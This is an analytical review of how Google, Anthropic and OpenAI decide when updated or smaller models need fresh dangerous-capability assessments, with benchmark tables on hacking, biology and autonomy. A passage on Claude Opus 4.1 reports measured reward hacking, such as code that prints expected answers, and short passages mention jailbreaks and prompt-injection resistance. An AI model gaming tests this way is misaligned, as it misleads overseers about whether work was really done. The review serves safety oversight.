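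The rules for updates are looser. Google treats different versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A later version needs another full assessment only if it meets two conditions:

1. It has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
2. Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

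To apply these conditions, staff compare the new version's origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores with those of the last version that had a full assessment. They may also run some quick dangerous capability tests. Comparing with the last fully assessed version is sensible because several small gains can then add up to a reason for testing. But the second condition leaves a lot to judgement, since Google can accept that a version is materially better and still decide not to reassess it.

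The framework does much less about late reports. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments and may also consider telling other organisations. The framework doesn't commit Google to publishing a report when it releases a model, so a repeat of the 2025 delay would not breach it.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the clearer process but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement. The review points out that Google does not specify who can block a deployment or when outside experts will take part.

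### Gemini 3: a preview with a report, and a mode without a card

Google had already changed its practice by the time it rewrote these rules. It published a card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and a separate report on the dangerous capability assessment. In the report, Google DeepMind also explained how it chose its threat scenarios and warned that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain. The model was still officially a preview, so Google had stopped treating such labels as a reason to withhold results, at least for its leading model. Zvi's newsletter on AI carried the complaint that Google had again failed to name its outside testers, which made its account impossible to confirm.

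A month later, Google released Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model based on Gemini 3 Pro, but did not publish a separate assessment of it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash is less capable. The argument is easy to follow, and readers can examine the evidence for it in the public Pro report.

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends more computation on reasoning before it answers. Google gave the earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its own model card in August 2025. The November 2026 list has no separate card for Gemini 3 Deep Think, so any results for the mode would have to be in the documents for the underlying model.

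There is a case for handling it that way, because a mode may use exactly the same model. Under its current framework, Google also tries to test models with suitable tools and amounts of computation, so that the results cover the systems people will build with them. A second assessment would add little if the testers gave Gemini 3 Pro as much time to reason as Deep Think does, but if they gave it much less, the results could understate what users of the mode can get. A short card stating the test conditions would settle whether the model is the same and how much reasoning time it was given, which readers can't learn from the word "mode".

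### What Google published on Gemini 3.5

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), dated 19 May, covers dangerous capabilities in two short paragraphs. The company again relied on its assessment of a stronger model, this time the February assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" relevant to the framework. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold, it also ran extra cyber tests and found the new model below the critical level. The card gives no scores for these tests.

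Google was also advertising the model as better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at real-world coding and agentic tasks, according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026). Both claims can be true, since a better programmer need not know more about pathogens. But coding and working independently are central to cyberattacks and to automating AI research. Google retested the model's cyberattack capabilities. It reported no new test for AI research, only the general finding that nothing material had changed, although its own advertising gives the most reason to test that area.

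In July 2026, Gemini 3.5 had a public safety assessment but no report comparable to the one on Gemini 3 Pro. Late that month, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed Gemini 3 Pro as the only model with a full report. Google has since added cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and three more Flash models, and one for Gemini 4 Argon in October. Google said in May that Gemini 3.5 Pro would follow a month later, but the list has no card for it.

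The newer Flash cards can be slow to use. For the rules on acceptable use, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card, which refers them to the 3.5 Flash card, and the chain continues through 3 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro.

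## Claude Opus 4.1: an incremental update

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, released in May. The launch post, *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), reported a score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified and promised "substantially larger improvements" within weeks. Anthropic's safety framework did not require a dangerous capability assessment of the update. The accompanying *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains why, quoting the rule Anthropic relied on, and compares the model's scores with those of Opus 4, the reference model. Neither OpenAI nor Google had published such results when they released GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

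### The "notably more capable" rule

The rule appears in section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if it met at least one of two conditions:

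1. On automated tests in risk-relevant areas, it had improved as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve it.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work on drawing out its capabilities had accumulated. Anthropic measured this in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of such work.

If a model met neither condition, "no further testing is necessary", although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, could still call for a comprehensive assessment. For that assessment, staff had to map the most likely routes to catastrophic harm, test a version of the model without its safety training, and allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. They also had to forecast how the results might change before the next round of testing.

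Effective compute is a measure of progress that counts better algorithms as well as more training computation. Computation alone can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page from a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. (Post-training is the training a model gets after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a very large body of text.)

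Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement a developer would get by training the reference model with K times as much computation. The definition suggests a way to estimate it. A developer trains several models by the same method with different amounts of compute, plots their test scores and fits a curve f, so that f(C) is the expected score at compute C. If a new model scores s, the developer finds the compute at which the curve reaches s and divides it by C₀, the compute used for the reference model:

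K = f⁻¹(s) / C₀

If the old method would have needed three times the compute to reach the new score, effective compute has tripled, even if the developer used no more compute than before. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as better software shifting the whole curve, so that each level of capability takes less compute to reach.

Anthropic made these estimates itself. During pretraining, it planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but its policy doesn't give the weights. Anthropic calls the method "an open research question" and allows for replacing the metric. The definition also refers to improvement in a pretrained model, so Anthropic needed the six-month condition to cover post-training.

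Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Outsiders could check the second because Opus 4 had been released less than three months earlier. They could not check the first, because Anthropic wrote in the addendum that effective compute had grown less than fourfold but gave no figure.

### The tests Anthropic ran anyway

Anthropic said new evaluations were "not required" but voluntarily ran a reduced set. It had already released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards (AI Safety Level 3, the stricter of the two levels it had defined in detail), and it gave Opus 4.1 the same ones. It therefore used the tests mainly to check whether the new model was still well below the next level. That level concerns models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, in biology, or fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, in AI research.

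The addendum includes these results:

| Area | Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Creative biology questions | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Biology | Long-form virology, first task | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Biology | Long-form virology, second task | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Cyber | Cybench challenges solved, out of 35 | 18 | 16 |
| Autonomy | Hard SWE-bench problems solved, out of 42 | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| Autonomy | Speeding up the training of a language model | 2.84 times | 2.99 times |
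| Autonomy | Speeding up a low-level computing routine | 58 times | 73 times |
| Autonomy | Training a model to play a text-based task | 0.425 | 0.625 |

The differences are mostly small and go in both directions. Opus 4.1 solved slightly fewer of the hard SWE-bench problems than Anthropic's threshold of 21, which is half of them. In the language-model training test, its speed-up was well below the fourfold one that Anthropic expected of an expert. It made minor gains on two of six further computational biology tasks. Every model scored low enough on four of those six to rule out the ability, but the scores on the other two did not rule it out.

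These tests could have detected a large jump in capability but not a modest one. Solving two more Cybench challenges out of 35 could easily be chance, particularly as Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 30 attempts. Anthropic also left out saturated tests, on which models already did too well for the results to be informative. That saved effort, but it left only the tests that were still hard for models, so it is less impressive that Opus 4.1 stayed below the critical thresholds on all the remaining autonomy tests.

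Anthropic also measured reward hacking, which means using a loophole to satisfy the letter of a task, such as writing code that prints the expected answer without solving the problem. The average rate was the same for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. On coding problems that invite cheating, a classifier flagged 12% of Opus 4.1's solutions and 9% of Opus 4's. The rate fell from 15% to 10% in one training environment and rose from 2% to 3% in another. Anthropic concluded that the new model might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use. This is a change in behaviour, not in dangerous capability, but it shows that an update can make a model slightly worse in one respect while improving it overall.

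The addendum also corrected two mistakes about Opus 4, the reference model. The Opus 4 card had reported that the model cheated on 5% of impossible coding tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. It had also misreported scores on two of five criteria in a test of the model's ability to evade the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. Anthropic fixed the first mistake in the original card in September, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4. Errors in the reference scores make comparisons with the reference model less reliable, and a developer that uses an exemption to skip testing altogether has fewer chances to discover them.

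### What it did not repeat

Anthropic ran no tests that needed human participants, including uplift trials and expert red-teaming. It also skipped the second of its two internal suites of AI research tests and its survey of how employees used the model. It ran only some of its cyber tests, saying the policy set no formal threshold for cyber capability. Government partners did no new testing before the release, and Anthropic said outside assessments of Opus 4 remained relevant.

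This was reasonable for a small update. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, agreed that some threshold is needed and thought the model very clearly did not need stronger safeguards, but found the criteria "a little loose" now that Anthropic was applying them.

Programmers seemed to notice a bigger change than the benchmarks showed, which was one reason for caution. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, reported a gain of one standard deviation on its test of junior developer tasks, about as large as the step from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Other users saw no difference, and reactions to a new model are noisy. But Anthropic had skipped the tests that would best have measured practical use, such as the staff survey.

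### How small updates add up

A rule for incremental updates has to say what each update is compared with. Anthropic's choice, the last comprehensively assessed model, is much safer than the obvious alternative of the previous release. Suppose that a developer issues six updates and each multiplies effective compute by 1.8:

| Update | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last fully assessed model | Total growth since the start |
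|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.83, so full assessment | 5.83 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 18.9 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 5.83, so full assessment | 34 |

Under Anthropic's rule, the third update passes the fourfold threshold, triggers a full assessment, and becomes the new reference model. If the developer compared each update only with its predecessor, none would reach the threshold, even though the sixth would have about 34 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model. Anthropic's rule is better but still leaves a gap, since the second update reaches the public with 3.24 times the effective compute of an assessed model, and a series of updates could get arbitrarily close to four times without triggering an assessment.

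The protection depends on counting only the full procedure as a "comprehensive" assessment. If Anthropic had counted its reduced tests of Opus 4.1 as comprehensive, Opus 4.1 would have become the new reference model without going through the expert and human tests.

The six-month limit adds a second way to trigger a full assessment. If the updates in the example arrive monthly, the limit makes no difference, because the third update passes the fourfold mark after three months. If they arrive every four months, the second update comes after eight months and needs a full assessment, even though effective compute has grown only 3.24-fold. The limit would also slightly improve the weaker rule, which compares each update only with its predecessor. Under that rule, monthly updates could still increase effective compute 34-fold before the six months were up.

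In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic estimates average yearly progress from 2018 to 2024: training compute grew 4.2 times, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and post-training improvements added a factor of 3, for a total of about 35. Anthropic used this figure to define a dangerous acceleration of AI progress, not to set the testing interval, but it also gives a rough idea of how much can change in six months. At those rates, compute and algorithms together grow about 3.4-fold in six months, just under the trigger, and post-training adds a factor of about 1.7. The compute and six-month conditions would therefore be met at nearly the same time, with a total gain of about sixfold between assessments.

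This calculation depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that put it at a factor of roughly three to four a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate, based on the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. At a factor of 60 a year, efficiency alone would contribute a factor of nearly 8 in six months, compared with about 1.7 at the policy's 2.8.

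### How a large gain in one skill could stay hidden

An average over many skills can hide a jump in one of them. Suppose the weighted mix covers four equally important areas, and a new model improves in one by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would produce, while the other three stay the same. The geometric average, the natural one for multiples, is the fourth root of ten, or about 1.8. A model with that gain in hacking could then look like one of the small updates in the table. Anthropic may weight its datasets in a way that avoids this, but the policy doesn't show how.

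An earlier Anthropic model had improved substantially without meeting the fourfold condition. In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 64% of problems in an internal agentic coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model did not reach a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic tested it anyway and found increased capability in risk-relevant areas, though not enough to cross its safety thresholds.

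More recent evidence suggests that models can improve substantially with little extra training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the curve method described above to reasoning models, which learn through post-training to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI probably used less than 20% more compute to turn GPT-4o into o1, but the improvement on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to using about nine times as much pretraining compute. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about ten times as much, with a range from one to a hundred times.

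These figures are rough because Epoch had few models to work with and had to guess which model each reasoning model came from. The benchmarks also cover science and mathematics rather than weapons or hacking. For the Claude models, Epoch attributed about half of the effect to the training and half to letting the model think for longer, which is not training. If the two contribute equally to a tenfold gain, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2. The training alone would then fall below Anthropic's fourfold threshold, even if the metric counted it in full.

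The closest thing to a measured jump in a dangerous skill is in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the success rate on capture-the-flag hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) attributes much of the model's progress in cybersecurity to its ability to keep working after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

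A general measure of ability barely changed in the same period. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate rose from 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 to 2 hours 42 minutes for the new model, with wide error margins. The security firm Irregular, which did not make full use of the new feature, found the new model's cyber skills similar to GPT-5's or slightly weaker. The new model solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. So whether testers saw a large improvement seems to have depended heavily on the tools they gave the model.

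Anthropic's next release, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also improved quickly at one skill. A small research team at Anthropic had worked on the model's ability to find and fix software flaws, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 did better on Cybench with one attempt per challenge than Opus 4.1 had done with ten, only two months after Opus 4.1 came out. With ten attempts, it solved 76.5% of the challenges, about twice the share Sonnet 3.7 had solved in February 2025. Neither company disclosed how much compute it used to train these models, so the two cases show that one skill can advance very quickly, but not that it did so below the fourfold threshold.

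Small teams can also get results from post-training. In September 2026, *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reported that seven people had used post-training to raise open-weight models' success by about 24% on one cybersecurity benchmark and about 10% on another set of hacking challenges. Post-training has helped less in biology, at least in one experiment. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to make OpenAI's open model gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, but the model still trailed o3 on all but one of the tests compared. Large hidden gains are therefore a more pressing worry for hacking, where a computer can check each attempt automatically, than for laboratory biology.

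### Would voluntary tests and the time limit catch it?

Anthropic can answer that it never relied on the fourfold condition alone. It tested both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.1 when the rule did not require it, and in 2024 it linked such testing to its promises to governments to run targeted tests before any major release. Even the reduced set of tests for Opus 4.1 included Cybench, the benchmark on which Sonnet 4.5 later improved sharply, so a jump of that size would have been hard to miss. Anthropic did not reduce its assessment of Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a full section of evaluations under the policy, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as AI research.

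This argument defends what Anthropic did well, but it defends the rule less well. A company under commercial pressure can drop a voluntary test without breaking any commitment, and the public may never learn that it considered running one. Automated tests can also miss a new ability if the testers lack the right tools, as Irregular's results suggest.

The six-month time limit is firmer, but capabilities can rise sharply before it expires. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score nearly tripled in three months, and Sonnet 4.5 arrived within five months of Opus 4, so neither jump would have triggered a six-month limit. At best, the limit restricts how long a model can be in public use before someone assesses it properly, and its wording may not guarantee even that. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 revision that introduced the six-month interval, objects that Anthropic promised only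 to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and argues for a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least that often. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum thread about the same revision, quotes the original 2023 rule, which required an evaluation every three months and after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even mid-training.

Anthropic could have closed much of the gap by requiring the reduced set of tests for every update and forecasting the scores in each dangerous area beforehand. A model that scored far above the hacking forecast would then go to the expert testers, regardless of its overall effective compute.

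## GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark: a smaller version of a tested model

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. A week later it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller and much faster version, and concluded that Spark had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI tested Spark, but its announcement gave no scores from those tests, so readers had to trust that the smaller model had lost enough ability to fall below the threshold.

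### Why the larger model counted as High

OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do what the threshold describes. But it could not rule this out, because the model had reached the warning score on all three of OpenAI's automated hacking tests.

Most of GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, came on one of the three tests, Cyber Range, which consists of complete attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. One scenario requires the model to control a machine over unreliable connections, which takes a lot of trial and error, and no earlier model had managed it reliably. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, where a model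 attacks web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

If GPT-5.3-Codex was High at all, it was probably near the lower edge of that category. OpenAI noted that the simulated networks were not well-defended targets, where monitoring could expose and disrupt an attack. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges in CyScenarioBench, which the security firm Irregular ran.

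### What OpenAI published about Spark

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) is mostly about speed. Spark produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. OpenAI released it as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, with API access for a few partners. The post compares Spark with GPT-5.3-Codex on two coding benchmarks but has only one sentence on dangerous capability tests. In it, OpenAI wrote that its standard process had included "baseline evaluations for cyber and other capabilities", without naming the tests or giving the results.

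It is unclear whether OpenAI considered Spark exempt from its Preparedness Framework or assessed it in full. The phrase OpenAI used for Spark, "plausible chance", comes from the framework's scope test, which suggests an exemption. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses the same phrase when discussing AI self-improvement, though that model had been through the full process. For Spark, the phrase could mean that OpenAI ran a few quick tests and stopped, or that it ran the whole automated suite and sent the results to its Safety Advisory Group.

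Either way, OpenAI probably did not break its promise to publish. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model. A research preview for one subscription tier arguably isn't a major deployment.

### Why the presumption for derived models does not help

OpenAI presumes that a derived model needs no extra safety measures only if it has found the original model to be below High. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so the case for Spark had to rest on Spark's own capabilities.

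AI self-improvement is different, because OpenAI had ruled out High capability in that area for the larger model, even though *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) called the model "instrumental in creating itself". If Spark was a derived model in the framework's sense, the presumption could cover it in this area, which may be why the Spark announcement mentions only cybersecurity and biology.

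OpenAI could also have avoided the argument about Spark's abilities. The scope test excludes a release if an existing Safeguards Report addresses its risks, and OpenAI had just written such a report on GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber risks. It could have released Spark with the same safeguards, which included automated monitoring of prompts and outputs, penalties for suspicious accounts, and identity checks for people who often used the riskiest functions. Anthropic took this approach when it gave Claude Opus 4.1 the safeguards of Opus 4.

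The announcement says that Spark had the same safety training as OpenAI's main models, but it doesn't mention monitoring or account checks. A jailbreak works by getting around safety training. If OpenAI overestimated how much capability Spark had lost, and Spark also lacked monitoring and account checks, a successful jailbreak would have given an attacker a model with High capability and few other safeguards.

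The ratings of weaker models also matter because OpenAI has relied on them to limit misuse. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it moved some suspicious users to a model that it rated below High in cybersecurity, which protects against misuse only if that rating is right.

### How distillation works

Spark handles only text, up to 128,000 tokens at a time, and OpenAI optimised it for quick responses. In its announcement, OpenAI calls Spark "a smaller version" of GPT-5.3-Codex but does not say how it made the model smaller or how many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) Spark has.

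A developer can train a small model from scratch on similar data, cut parts out of a large one, or use distillation. Distillation is the method that most directly copies ability from one model to another. It usually goes like this:

1. The developer chooses a strong model as the teacher and a model with fewer parameters as the student.
2. It gives the teacher a large set of prompts and records the answers, often including the written reasoning that led to them.
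3. It discards bad answers. For programming tasks, a computer can do this by running the code.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time.
5. It trains the student further, for example to refuse dangerous requests.

In the fourth step, the developer adjusts the student to make the teacher's text more probable. If the teacher answered a prompt x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, and q is the probability the student assigns to each token given everything before it, training minimises this loss:

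L = −[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

A developer that owns the teacher can do better, because it can also see how probable the teacher considered every alternative token. Suppose that the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The text alone shows the student one token, usually the first. The full set of probabilities also shows that the second was a reasonable choice and the third a less likely one, so the student learns more from each example. The developer then minimises the gap between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's q, summed over all possible tokens:

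D = Σ p log(p / q)

The gap is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

This procedure gives some reason to expect the student to lose some of the teacher's abilities more than others. If the developer chooses mainly programming prompts for training, the student should keep more of the teacher's programming skill than of its chemistry knowledge. The student also has fewer parameters for storing obscure facts. Leaving dangerous prompts out of the training set limits the student's hacking ability less than its knowledge of dangerous biology, because much of the skill hacking requires is ordinary programming.

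### How much ability smaller models keep

A month after Spark, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini and published scores for it alongside those of GPT-5.4, which it treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4 mini and nano* does not describe the small models as distilled, so the comparison shows what smaller versions keep, whatever the method. These are some of the scores from the launch post and the system card, in per cent:

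| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 57.7 | 54.4 | 94 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 75.1 | 60.0 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 93.0 | 88.0 | 95 |
| Finding details in texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens | 79.3 | 33.6 | 42 |
| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges | 88.2 | 81.3 | 92 |
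| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 86.3 | 83.3 | 97 |
| ProtocolQA (fixing laboratory protocols) | 42.5 | 33.6 | 79 |

GPT-5.4 mini kept nearly all of GPT-5.4's score on tests of software engineering and science, but less than half on a test with very long texts. GPT-4.1 mini had also stayed close to the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a science benchmark. When both scores are near the top, however, a smaller model can keep a high share of the larger one's score and still fail noticeably more often. On the capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.4 mini failed roughly one and a half times as often as GPT-5.4, about 19% of the time compared with 12%.

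OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-5.4 mini below High in cybersecurity, and the reason isn't clear from the two hacking scores it published. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower on CVE-Bench than the 87% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.2-Codex, which was below High, so that test can't be what separates the two ratings. Cyber Range, which had set GPT-5.3-Codex apart from its predecessor, is probably more informative. OpenAI's appendix on GPT-5.4 mini includes no Cyber Range result and gives no reasoning on cybersecurity.

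### When the smaller model did better

One of OpenAI's small models beat a larger one on an earlier version of Cyber Range, which had five scenarios. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini through the scenarios 30 times each. Without help, the larger model solved none, while the smaller one solved the same easy scenario twice, which could be luck.

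The difference was clearer when OpenAI gave both models a rough plan of attack. The larger model then occasionally solved two of the easier scenarios. The smaller one solved one scenario consistently and two others a few times, and was the first OpenAI model to solve a harder one, an attack on an online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model usually stopped working sooner. It found that neither model was close to High, so the smaller one's lead had no practical consequence in that case.

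The result shows that how two models rank can depend on how long each keeps trying. This matters for Spark because OpenAI gave it a "lightweight" working style, which means that by default it makes small edits and does not run tests unless the user asks. A model tested with those defaults would probably do badly at a long attack. An attacker could tell it to keep going, so testers would have to do the same for a fair test. OpenAI hasn't said how it set Spark up for its evaluations.

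### Whether smaller models refuse as often

A small model may differ from a large one in how often it holds back answers, as well as in ability. On a test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-5.4 mini gave more correct answers than GPT-5.4 (71.7% against 65.0%), apparently because it held back less often. When OpenAI also gave credit for refusals, deliberately limited answers and cases of cheating, GPT-5.4 scored 83.8% and the mini scored 77.8%.

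The larger model therefore probably knew more, but a user who simply asked the questions would have got more correct answers from the smaller one, even though OpenAI had given the mini its full safety training, including for biology. This is only weak evidence that small models refuse less, because it is a single test and OpenAI does not separate refusals from the other cases. It does suggest that "the same safety training", as OpenAI described Spark's, does not necessarily produce the same behaviour.

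Size made little consistent difference to another kind of safety, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in search results and other tool outputs. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the largest of three models scored 0.910 for this resistance, the middle one 0.946 and the smallest 0.897.

### GPT-5.4 mini got an explanation for biology

OpenAI did explain why it rated GPT-5.4 mini below High in biology, but it based the explanation on a comparison with GPT-5, not on the model being smaller than GPT-5.4. In August 2025 OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High in biology because it was "on the cusp" of the threshold. By March 2026 it had changed its mind, citing the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with only the internet. OpenAI called this compelling evidence that GPT-5 had not reached High,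 and concluded that GPT-5.4 mini, being about as good at biology, had not reached it either.

The scores support the comparison fairly well. The mini model scored below GPT-5 on three of four automated biology tests. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, reasoning that attackers might get around some of them, the mini model scored higher on three of the four, but by at most about five points.

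The argument about GPT-5 is less convincing. The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect, and participants got access to GPT-5 only partway through, so "compelling" seems too strong. OpenAI also lowered the rating of the reference model and then used the new rating to clear another model, so any mistake about GPT-5 would affect both decisions. But it published the scores and the reasoning, so readers can dispute them.

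When OpenAI released Spark in February, it still publicly held that GPT-5 was close enough to High to need the safeguards. A model as good at biology as GPT-5 would surely have had a plausible chance of reaching the threshold. So either Spark was clearly weaker than GPT-5 in biology, or OpenAI had already changed its view of GPT-5 but had not yet announced it. Spark's scores on the biology tests that don't use images would have done much to show which was true.

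### When "it is smaller" is good evidence

The argument from size is strongest when the larger model is far below the threshold, because the smaller one could then match or even slightly exceed its ability and still stay below it. When the larger model is at or above the threshold, the developer has to show how much ability the smaller one has lost in the dangerous area, which can't be inferred from its size. For example, GPT-5.4 mini lost almost nothing on CVE-Bench but more than half of the larger model's score on very long texts.

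OpenAI itself has treated closeness to a threshold as a reason to test more. GPT-5 Pro is a setting that gives gpt-5-thinking more computation for each answer. For ordinary safety tests, OpenAI relied on the standard version's results, but it tested the Pro setting separately in biology because the model was near the High threshold there.

Spark's parent was near the High threshold. That meant Spark needed testing, but it also supports OpenAI's case, because a modest loss of capability could be enough to put Spark below the threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex, which was below High, completed 8 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios. Spark would have matched that result by failing four of the 12 scenarios its parent completed. A small model built for quick edits seems most likely to fall short on long attacks, so OpenAI's conclusion about cybersecurity was probably right.

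Speed is a reason for some doubt. A model that fails more often can make up for it by trying more often, at least where an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a large model succeeds 40% of the time and a small one only 10%, but the small one can make ten attempts while the large one makes one. The small model then has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores partly account for this, since each model gets 12 attempts at each challenge. But every model gets the same number, so the scores don't reflect a fast model's ability to make more attempts. In a real attack, failures can also alert the defenders, which is one reason OpenAI measures how consistently a model succeeds.

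Size is also becoming a less reliable guide to whether a model reaches the threshold, because the threshold stays fixed while each new generation of small models improves. GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.0% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5 mini. By May 2026, OpenAI was treating a model from its faster Instant line as High in both cybersecurity and biology for the first time, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). In July it gave the same ratings to all three sizes of GPT-5.6, including Luna, the cheapest. It matched the safeguards to each model's abilities. For example, it gave the two larger models new classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

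OpenAI has continued to document its cheaper models. It updated two of the GPT-5.6 models in August, and its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* again rated both as High in cybersecurity and biology. Its *Deployment safety* page lists later reports on cheaper GPT-6 models, including an October addendum for GPT-6 Luna and one for GPT-6.1 Terra.

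## Claude Opus 5: no more capable than a model already assessed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological dangers. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more dangerous than Claude Mythos 5, the stronger model it had assessed shortly before. It could not argue, as OpenAI had for Spark, that the model was a cut-down version of another. Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had ever measured on its general capability index, though by less than one point. Anthropic published its scores and reasoning, so readers can check most of the argument.

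### What version 3 of the policy requires

Version 3 dropped the fourfold rule that had exempted Claude Opus 4.1 and split assessment between system cards and Risk Reports, which cover all public models every three to six months. In each release's system card, Anthropic states whether the model changes its latest view of overall risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a separate analysis of a new public model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis of any other model can wait for the next Risk Report. The policy does not promise a system card with each release; Anthropic makes that promise in the system cards themselves.

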